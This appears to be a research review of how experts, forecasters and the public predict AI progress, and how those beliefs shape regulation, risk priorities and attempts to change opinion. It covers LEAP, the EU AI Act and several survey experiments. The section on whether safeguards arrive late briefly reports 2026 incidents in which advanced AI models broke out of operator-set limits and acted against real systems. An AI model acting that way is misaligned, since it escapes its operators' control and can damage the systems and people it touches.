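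These figures show that exposure differs, but not that it changes what people expect. If it did, employees of AI companies, who often see models before anyone else, should forecast the fastest progress. On LEAP, their forecasts were much the same as the economists'. This is weak evidence, because only 20 of the panel's industry experts work for the five leading companies, and economists who study new technology probably use strong models themselves. Among the public, the Prolific and Swedish surveys found no sign that familiarity with AI makes people expect it sooner, but neither recorded whether people had used the best models for hard work, the kind of exposure Karpathy had in mind.

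Exposure to AI also does little to explain why some people think it is moving too fast. Axios describes "resisters", who understand AI and want no part of it. Young Americans use chatbots more than older Americans do, yet they have grown more worried about AI.

Low expectations may also cause low use. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, questions the "capability gap" that OpenAI sees between what its models can do and what people do with them. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he emphasizes that 80% of users turn to ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most. If they can't think of anything to do with it on an average day, the product may not suit them. In that case, light users are right that AI has changed little for them, and they would learn little about their own lives from a demonstration of what it does for programmers.

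### Tests, products and jobs

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI moves at different speeds at different stages. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their joint work, Narayanan describes four stages: the invention of methods, such as language models; the development of products that use them, such as an AI code editor; early adoption, when individuals try out the products; and adaptation, when people and organisations change how they work. Tests of models measure only the first stage.

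Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, according to a summary of their essay by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive. Narayanan points out that 40% of American adults were using generative AI when it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The two compare AI with electricity, which did little for factories until their owners rebuilt them around it. They call AI a "normal" technology but do not mean that it is unimportant, since they count electricity as normal too. A legal scholar who reviewed the essay for Jotwell, a site about new legal research, expected many readers to misread the label, though in a useful way.

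Software gives the best test so far of whether fast progress at one stage reaches the next. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared their later activity. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

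| What the developers produced | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 1,600% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

Four app marketplaces showed even less change for consumers. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the extra apps are poor or people have not found them yet, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which.

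They explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. In their model each stage combines the output of the stage before, $x$, with human effort, $h$. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input makes up poorly for a lack of the other. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is a simplification for illustration, the output is

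$$y=\left(\tfrac12 x^{-3}+\tfrac12 h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Starting from $x=h=1$, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. So a programmer who reports ten times as much code and a customer who reports the same apps as last year are both right.

Demirer and colleagues could not randomly assign the tools, had little data on private code and none on software companies write for internal use, and could judge quality only from ratings and downloads. The effect on releases was only 10% for autocomplete alone, so it has grown as the tools improved. That is compatible with the objection in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that effects that are gradual at first need not follow the path of earlier technologies.

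If attention matters, people who agree about AI's abilities should still disagree about its effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tested this with economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. Each person gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and forecast economic growth overall and under each scenario. The researchers then split the variance of the growth forecasts, $Y$, using the scenarios, $S$:

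$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid S)\right]+\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S]\right)$$

The first term is the variance that would remain if everyone knew which scenario would happen, and the second is the variance that comes from not knowing. Each term is divided again into individual economists' uncertainty and disagreement between economists. For growth in 2030, disagreement about what happens within a scenario made up 16.1% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario will happen made up 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was individual economists' uncertainty.

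This contradicts a 2025 analysis by Cunningham, who concluded that people disagree about AI but hardly at all about economics. Despite the 0.3% figure, economists do disagree about the pace of AI progress. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. This disagreement hardly affects the growth forecasts because the median forecast was 2.0% under slow progress and 3.3% under rapid progress, a small difference next to each economist's uncertainty. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different AI abilities under the same label, which would count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics.

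Attention cannot fully explain the gap between experts and the public, because the public in LEAP gave lower forecasts than the experts for both a mathematics test and work hours.

### Extending trends or starting from history

LEAP's panellists explain their forecasts in writing, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations. On many questions, the high forecasts extend a recent trend, while the low ones are based on history or on a physical or legal obstacle.

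| Question | Reasons for high forecasts | Reasons for low forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics test | Scores had been rising by about five points every couple of months | Progress follows an S-curve and the steep part is over |
| Driverless ride-hailing | Waymo's service was more than doubling every year | Companies have overpromised before, and each city needs its own adjustments |
| AI-discovered drugs | Such drugs do better in early trials and design is getting faster | Approval typically takes more than ten years |
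| Scientific papers that use AI | The share roughly tripled between 2018 and 2022 | Scientists resist change and cannot see how AI reaches its answers |

Extending a trend and starting from a historical base rate (how often or how quickly similar things have happened) can give very different answers from the same data. Someone who extends a trend must decide how long its causes will last. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes how the AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Such a forecast will be too early if growth in computing power slows. Someone who starts from history must decide which technologies AI resembles. When discussing white-collar jobs, for example, some panellists noted that workers had adapted to every earlier technology, and others replied that those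 technologies could not write and analyse data.

Superforecasters have a reputation for starting from base rates, and they predicted slower progress than the experts more often than the reverse. Yet they expected faster progress than the experts on AI-discovered drugs and eight-hour software tasks. Forecasting methods therefore vary by question and are not specific to either group. The forecasters' rationales are also weaker evidence of causes than they appear, since a person may choose a number by instinct and find the reasons afterwards. Even when panellists agree on a number, their reasons can conflict. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panellists attribute high company valuations to a bubble and others to AI agents that will bring in far more revenue.

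METR's 2025 pilot with the institute was closer to an experiment. Its 8 experts and 10 superforecasters first estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029, then estimated it again assuming certain test results.

| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

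The two groups almost agreed when given the same hypothetical result. If we treat the superforecasters' medians as one person's, the rise from 8% to 18% implies that they gave such a result at most a 44% chance, because 18% of 44% already accounts for the whole 8%. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from disagreement about whether AI would reach that level soon. The experts' median barely moved, which is harder to interpret. They may have been nearly sure of the result already or thought it mattered little to their forecast, and with eight people a single answer can shift the median.

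Other results did less to bring the experts and superforecasters together. Both groups expected AI to beat people soon at RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine learning tasks, so a high score would have given them little new information. Assuming that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the expert group thought a speed-up more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

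The largest gap was over the consequences of AI progress. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming that AI progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold, did not close the gap. Experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI. They also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extremes. With 18 participants, the result is tentative, but like the economists' answers, it suggests that new evidence about AI's abilities will settle disagreements about those abilities sooner than disagreements about their effects.

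### Underestimating exponential growth

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that when something grows by a constant percentage, people tend to project it forward in something closer to a straight line. Most of the evidence comes from number series, savings and debt, and epidemics. The error would matter a great deal for AI. If the longest task AI can manage takes one hour now, and that length doubles every seven months, it would reach about 380 hours after five years. Someone who saw the first doubling add one hour, and expected another hour every seven months, would predict less than ten.

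Some of LEAP's results fit this pattern, most clearly the late dates that the experts and the public gave for eight-hour tasks. One expert wrote that "people fundamentally don't think in exponentials" and that 2040 is a long time away in technology.

Another expert argued the opposite, that growth in nature, such as that of bacteria, always levels off. Someone who reasons this way understands exponential growth but expects it to end. The forecast alone does not show whether a person miscalculated or made a considered judgement, and the panel's rationales contain many arguments for a slowdown.

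Soon after LEAP's fourth wave, a model reached the experts' 2030 forecast on a coding test, but even this case is ambiguous. The forecast was 33%, up from 14% in 2026. The test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. One commenter on the institute's post pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem and together had solved three, which makes the jump look smaller. A test score also can't grow exponentially for long, because it stops at 100%.

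The bias would lead people with little practice in compound growth to forecast slow progress, so it does not explain the Americans who expected AGI within two years. It may still explain part of the public's lower long-range forecasts on LEAP. To test this, researchers would need to show people AI's past growth as an unlabeled curve, ask them to continue it, and compare their answers with their own AI forecasts.

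### Incentives and sources

AI companies gain investment, staff and customers if people believe that powerful AI is close. *The Economist*, in an article quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that some of the grandest claims had "at least one eye on marketing". Blaming slow adoption on users can help the same companies, because if the models are already good enough and customers use them badly, disappointing results are no reason to doubt the next model. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft began 2026 by arguing that users had become the bottleneck. At the time, OpenAI was reportedly considering plans that cost up to $20,000 a month.

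Sceptics have interests too. Good Judgment sells the work of human forecasters, and Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book. Open Philanthropy, which has long been concerned about advanced AI, paid for LEAP's white paper and the study of economists. However, the project included the sceptical side, since Narayanan co-wrote the white paper.

Having something to gain from a belief does not show that the belief is insincere, and the best available test gives mixed results. The heads of leading AI companies have publicly predicted human-level or better AI between 2026 and 2029, but the forecasts of company employees on LEAP, who could win prizes for accuracy, did not differ noticeably from those of the other experts. Industry leaders may therefore predict faster progress in public than people in the industry privately expect. But founders of AI companies may have expected rapid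 progress long before they had anything to sell, and the forecasts of a small group of employees cannot show what their chief executives privately believe.

There is better evidence that people's trust in a source affects their forecasts. On the Millennium Prize question, panellists with access to the same news gave very different weight to Demis Hassabis's statement. One panellist with a low forecast dismissed the predictions of "corporate spokespeople with vested interests".

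Officials and journalists pass on what they hear, as von der Leyen did, to people who never read the reasoning behind it. Good Judgment complains that every few months a new benchmark result excites journalists and the headlines lose the nuance. Journalists can report a record score as a dated event, but they rarely cover a hospital that spends three years fitting AI into its routines. This could lead newspaper readers to perceive faster progress than they see at work, but that is conjecture. Testing it would require comparing people's news sources with their forecasts.

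Surveys also give respondents information that can affect their answers. Karger and colleagues prominently displayed past economic figures beside their questions, and acknowledge that this may have kept forecasts too close to the historical record. The economists they surveyed forecast growth of about 3.5% a year in the best AI scenario, far below the 30% that some researchers have discussed. Showing half of a panel the economic figures and the other half AI's recent test scores would show how much of that caution came from the figures.

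## How beliefs about pace affect which risks get attention

A regulator can act on a complaint about a biased hiring program within months, but writing a law, training inspectors or negotiating a treaty takes years. These slower projects have to start before anyone can see whether a forecast of AI progress was right, so which ones people treat as urgent depends partly on when they expect the danger to arrive.

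### Lead times

The lead time of a safeguard is the time between starting work on it and having it in force. Suppose that officials in 2026 are considering a rule for very capable AI systems that will take six years to draft, pass and enforce, and so will be ready in 2032. They could start now, or wait a year for better evidence and have the rule in 2033. Suppose also that the danger begins in year $T$ and that the rule would prevent an amount of harm $h$ in every year after that. On average, waiting costs roughly

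$$h\times P(T\le 2032)$$

because the extra year without the rule does damage only if the danger has already begun.

The probability that officials put in this formula depends on whom they believe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed national security practitioners, and 63% thought AGI-like systems were at least as likely as not by 2032. The median expert answers on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (an 80% chance that it arrives this century, times a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 if so), and a lower chance by 2032.

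The 63% is a share of respondents and the 20% is a probability, so they can't be compared directly. The median practitioner gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032, so a fairer comparison is 50% by 2032 against something under 20%. LEAP's definition is also stricter and could be met years later. AGI is only a proxy for the danger, since criminals can use AI for hacking long before AGI exists.

Even so, a gap this wide can change a decision. Suppose the drawbacks of starting the rule a year early, including staff time and the risk of writing a bad rule on thin evidence, add up to 3 units. An official who accepts the 50% probability should start now if the harm exceeds 6 units a year, while one who accepts 20% should start only if it exceeds 15. Their disagreement about pace therefore matters only for harms between 6 and 15 units a year. This range widens as the second official's probability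 falls, reaching an upper limit of 30 units at 10%.

The formula suits harms that build up year after year, such as fraud, but not a single irreversible catastrophe, because a rule that arrives afterwards is useless. A rule that takes years to prepare may seem premature to someone who expects the catastrophe much later. But someone who is sure that it will come by 2029 gains nothing from a rule that will be ready in 2032, and will prefer measures that take months or try to slow the technology down. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter that, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe it, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

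Another response is to avoid relying on any date. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, treats a wide range of timelines as plausible, including AGI before 2030, because existing forecasts vary and technology is hard to forecast. It concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures they could put in place if AGI came soon. This is sensible for a company that can change its own procedures quickly. A legislature has fewer measures of that kind and still has to decide whether to begin those that take six years.

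### The cost of being wrong in each direction

If officials underestimate the pace of AI progress, their safeguards arrive late. In *AGI and Democracy*, Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal argue that the public may lose the chance to shape the AGI project if it does not do so now. The people building the most advanced systems think they will reach AGI in two to five years, and even some of the most sceptical researchers do not rule it out this decade. Lazar and Pascal are partly concerned with whether democracies should allow companies to pursue AGI at all, which would be hard to reconsider once somebody had built it.

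This case does not depend on believing that AGI is near. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of existential-risk talk, argues that unlikely dangers deserve attention if they are severe enough. A 1% chance of 100 million deaths is as bad, on average, as one million certain deaths. Such calculations are weak because nobody can check whether someone who says 1% should have said 0.01%, which would make the expected number of deaths a hundred times smaller.

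If officials overestimate the pace, they may write rules for systems that do not arrive, or that look nothing like what they imagined. They also spend time they could have given to problems people already have. The best-known statement of this criticism is a 2023 editorial in Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argues that the idea of an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete over AI, which helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. It also objects that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Salvaggio asks why chatbots and image generators should define a period with crises in public health, climate and democracy.

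The two errors are not equally easy to correct. A legislature can amend a premature rule, although it often doesn't, whereas nobody can undo a disaster. But believing that progress is rapid can also lead to dangerous decisions. A defence ministry that thinks its rivals are about to get much better AI may deploy a system without proper testing.

### How much faster progress would change the risks

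In the ninth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Panellists answered once assuming slow progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress.

| Median expert's chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
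| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters with high and low estimates agreed that the main reason for the difference is that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. This is a version of the lead-time argument. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into adopting protective rules before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity.

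Forecasts of present harms depend much less on the pace of AI progress. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected these losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Rapid progress raises the forecast for cybercrime by about half, but multiplies the forecast for catastrophe by five for 2050 and by more than twelve for 2030. An official's view of AI's pace should therefore affect spending on preparing for catastrophe much more than spending on fighting cybercrime, where the experts expect losses to more than double by 2031 in either case.

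The effect on the overall risk is smaller than the table suggests, because nobody is certain which kind of progress will happen. If these two kinds were the only possibilities, an expert who gives rapid progress a 10% chance should put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2.8%, and one who gives it a 50% chance should put it at 6%. A fivefold difference in the probability of rapid progress therefore only about doubles the estimated risk.

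A six-year rule may come too late for smaller disasters even if AGI is decades away. The experts' median forecast was a 62% chance of an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the median forecast gives a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031 and an even chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a probability of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, neither of which requires AGI.

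Surveys also define "catastrophe" differently. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. That is at least ten times the probability LEAP's median expert gave for 2030 under rapid progress. The MIT experts must have had much smaller events in mind, since LEAP's definition requires roughly 800 million deaths. The national security survey used a threshold of 10 million.

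### Whether people's timelines match their priorities

LEAP's panellists said how they think the speed of AI progress would affect the risks. Their answers do not show whether people who expect fast progress care about different risks from those who expect slow progress, and there is little evidence on that.

The most direct evidence comes from a survey of 59 people before they attended an invitation-only meeting on existential risk in 2026. Their median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2033. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards devoting more resources to the risk of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards devoting fewer. The lead-time argument predicts this pattern.

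However, timelines were only loosely related to estimates of the danger. The correlation between a person's AGI date and their estimate of existential risk was −0.25, so people with earlier dates tended to see more danger, but dates accounted for only about 6% of the variation. With 59 people, that correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The organisers also chose the attendees for their concern about these risks, and people who already fear AI may be readier to believe that it is close. The survey cannot distinguish this from the reverse, in which expecting AGI soon makes people more afraid.

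Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, of whom 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.18, industry staff 2.93 and AI safety researchers 1.86. These results do not establish that expecting AGI later reduces concern, because the statement combines a date with a judgement about what deserves worry, and Field did not ask when respondents expected AGI. The paper's "timelines" are respondents' views on when people *should* build it.

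The other answers suggest that people who think AGI is far away do not always dismiss its risks. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least about 19% must have agreed with both statements. Preferences about speed were more closely tied to beliefs about control. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

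Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts. One was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near-future scenario, and another was a magazine article that did not mention AGI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to establish an effect. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, roughly ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

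People who expect AGI soon do not necessarily rank familiar dangers lower, either. The typical respondent among the national security practitioners expected AGI-like systems within six years. Yet 72% of the group put misuse by adversaries among their top three threats from AI and 51% included automated disinformation, while only 39% included people gradually ceding control to AI. The much larger group of researchers in the UCL survey, who were asked for a single worry, also named misuse most often.

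### Experiments on distraction

Critics often claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments run between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, 1,500 of them British and the rest American, and published their hypotheses before collecting the data.

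One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

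The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. Because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, they corrected for the chance that some would look significant by luck, and the table reflects this correction.

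| Rating of AI's immediate harms | First test | Repeat in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Only the fall in perceived impact fits the distraction claim, but it was just short of statistical significance and did not appear in the third study, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000. If anything, the other results point towards more concern about immediate harms. In the third study, participants in all groups thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to cause them.

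This is good evidence against a large distraction effect on individuals, at least in the minutes after they read a few headlines, but much weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every harm highly, whereas a minister with a fixed staff has to choose between them. The headlines were about how bad AI could be, not how soon it would arrive. An experiment on pace would have to give people different arrival dates for AI and then make them divide a limited sum between risks.

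### Whether institutions neglect present harms

A regulator's agenda could shift even if the public's worries did not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, finds that experiments provide evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

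*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction argument into steps. Critics must show that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, or gives technology executives more prominence, and then that these effects draw attention from present harms. The paper questions the first step because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk. It also questions whether more investment must mean less attention to present harms, noting that companies worry a good deal about immediate harms that could damage their brands. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well be a distraction.

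The critics have a stronger case that companies benefit financially from claims about AGI. The AI Now Institute's critique of the industry, *The AGI Mythology*, describes AGI's promised effects on society as central to the companies' sales pitch to investors. But the critics have offered arguments, with little data, about whether the companies' gain has left regulators with fewer staff to work on hiring discrimination.

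Officials paid less attention to severe AI risks in 2025 even as shorter timelines gained acceptance among them. International AI meetings in 2023 and 2024 concentrated on safety, but policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in February 2025 (Brookings, 2025). The Brookings commentary welcomed this for the time being, because resources were limited and other risks were more urgent, but insisted that policymakers still needed to understand the existential threat. In May 2025, von der Leyen told an EU budget conference that the Commission now expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year. Politics and competition between countries evidently influence the agenda too, and they can outweigh beliefs about pace.

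### Whether safeguards arrive late

The evidence that institutions have been unprepared is clearer. The national security practitioners said that no mechanism existed for acting on a warning sign that people were losing control of an AI system. Soon after the survey closed, in July and August 2026, several incidents came to light in which advanced AI models broke out of the limits their operators had set and acted against real systems. Safety researchers had long discussed this possibility in theory, but officials improvised their responses. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount, a congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records.

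Officials may have been unprepared because they underestimated the pace of AI progress, because they lacked the staff or legal power to act, or both.

The European Union's AI Act shows how long the process can take. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended use, banning a few uses and placing strict duties on others, such as hiring and credit decisions. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, although OpenAI had released the language model GPT-3 the year before. By late 2021, governments in the Council of the EU were discussing how to treat such models, and the Council's position of December 2022 included some provisions for them. ChatGPT had launched only six days before the Council adopted that position, so it cannot have prompted the first revisions.

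It did make the issue much more prominent. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the makers of "foundation models", the large models that other products rely on. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act became law in August 2024. Since 2 August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents.

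The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026, when it gained powers that include asking a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Some LEAP panellists had named these powers as the earliest plausible trigger for a government to block an AI release. Enforcement began five years and three months after the original proposal, close to the six years in the worked example. In the three years and eight months between ChatGPT's launch and the start of enforcement, AI went from chatbots that often got sums wrong to systems that can prove long-standing mathematical conjectures.

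The case supports part of each critique. Legislators who had seen what ChatGPT could do wrote rules that the Commission had not thought necessary in 2021, and those rules came into force long after the release of the models they were meant for. A better forecast might have led to earlier rules, but the law's structure also contributed to the omission. A law organised around intended use has no obvious place for a model without one, however quickly such models improve.

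Negotiators of the EU AI Act spent some of the final talks on general-purpose models, time that could have gone to other provisions. But the bans and the duties for hiring, credit and similar uses stayed in the law, so attention to powerful models did not displace the rules on present harms. The new rules also did not clearly favour large companies, because the heaviest duties apply to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, a threshold that most small developers never approach.

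## Attempts to correct beliefs about AI progress

Negotiators of the EU's AI Act might have written rules for general-purpose models sooner if they had known in 2021 how fast those models would improve. Several research teams have tried to change people's beliefs about AI by giving them dates, political arguments and personal stories, having them use AI, and asking them to debate opponents for months.

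An attempt to correct beliefs about AI progress can succeed by making them more accurate, by bringing groups that disagree closer together, or by changing what people want governments and companies to do. It can achieve one of these without the others. Two groups can come to agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong, and someone can learn exactly what AI can do without changing their mind about any law.

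Accuracy is the hardest of these to check because it requires asking people what AI can already do or will soon do, and few of the experiments did. Most were also about AI's dangers or its effect on jobs, so they are only indirect evidence about how fast people think AI is improving.

### Telling people when AI will take jobs

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about AI when they read that it will threaten jobs soon. They surveyed 2,440 American adults and randomly assigned them to four groups, according to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from Menon's university, UC Merced. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace workers such as software engineers, teachers and nurses, and each was given a different year for this (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth read no date. All participants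 then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

Menon and Zhang were testing an idea from psychology that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely, so an earlier date should make the threat feel more real. The earlier dates did not significantly increase worry about job loss, and support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation hardly changed. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), which reproduces the abstract of their journal article, adds that the three texts taken together raised concern about unemployment caused by technology, but not support for any policy.

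Only the 2060 date, the furthest away, significantly raised people's worry about losing their job. Menon and Zhang suggest that this date seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. This is plausible, but they compared three dates on many questions, so one comparison could easily look significant by chance. Also, a significant result for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 do not show that the two dates had different effects.

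The experiment could not make beliefs more accurate, because each group read a different date and at most one of the dates could be right. AI had not replaced most teachers or nurses by the end of 2026, so the people who dismissed that date were right.

The sample was also too small to detect modest effects. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, two groups of that size must differ by nearly 6 percentage points to reach statistical significance. The results are good evidence that a date alone does not change opinion much, but they cannot rule out a change of three or four points.

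*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports that an earlier series of studies by Zhang similarly found that information about the risk of automation changed people's factual beliefs but not their policy views. It also cites an experiment in which such information made people more willing to slow technological change, but no more willing to compensate the workers it harmed. Evidently, people can take in information about AI and respond in ways that those providing it did not expect.

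### Political statements about AI

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, a sample large enough to detect small effects. Some respondents read a statement by a fictional politician about AI and automation, and a control group read nothing. An optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, a pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and a balanced one combined the two and said that the future was uncertain.

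In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how the statements changed people's views, in percentage points.

| Change compared with the control group | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mention job losses as a concern | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but an experiment the size of Menon and Zhang's would probably have missed half of them. The statements also brought people's views slightly closer together. The pessimistic one had more effect on people who started out positive about AI, and the optimistic one on people who started out negative.

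Changing people's opinions did not make them more willing to act. Battiston and colleagues asked respondents whether they would sign a Change.org petition and gave them a link to it. Reading the optimistic or the balanced statement lowered the share who said they would sign by about 3 points. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign, but only around 3% did. Since so few people followed through, a 4-point shift in survey answers is weak evidence about how people will vote.

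The experiment also did not test whether people can learn how fast AI is progressing. Its statements made claims about jobs but gave no facts about what AI can do or how quickly it has improved, and Battiston and colleagues measured knowledge only beforehand. At that point, 24% of the control group knew that chatbots work by prediction rather than by following fixed rules or imitating the human brain. Random guessing among these three options would have produced a higher share. Many respondents apparently had a mistaken idea of how chatbots work, which may be harder to correct than having no idea.

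### Using AI first-hand

If people underrate AI because they have not seen what it can do, using it should change their minds. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia came closest to testing this in July 2023. They recruited 1,041 working-age UK adults who already had ChatGPT accounts and gave them three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complex text. They encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

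They had predicted that people who used ChatGPT would become more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI, but neither happened. Users rated their chance of being replaced by AI or other software within five years no higher than the others did. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit its use. Yet their support for publicly funded retraining rose, and they placed themselves further to the left politically.

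Haslberger and colleagues think users saw AI as good for themselves but worried about other workers. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. The explanation would fit the polls in which Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs even as they use it more and more.

The experiment clearly changed people's priorities and brought some groups' views closer together. In the control group, people with a university degree supported state help with jobs and training more than people without one, but this gap disappeared among those who used ChatGPT. The design cannot show whether users' beliefs became more accurate, because it will not be clear until 2028 whether AI would replace someone's job within five years.

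Participants were also using a far weaker system than today's. ChatGPT in 2023 could tidy up an email, but many participants had accounts and must already have known that. Programmers who watch an agent finish several days' worth of programming might react differently, as might people who see a demonstration in which AI looks more like a replacement than a helper. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for regulating AI, but not for redistributing income.

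### Personal stories and a public talk

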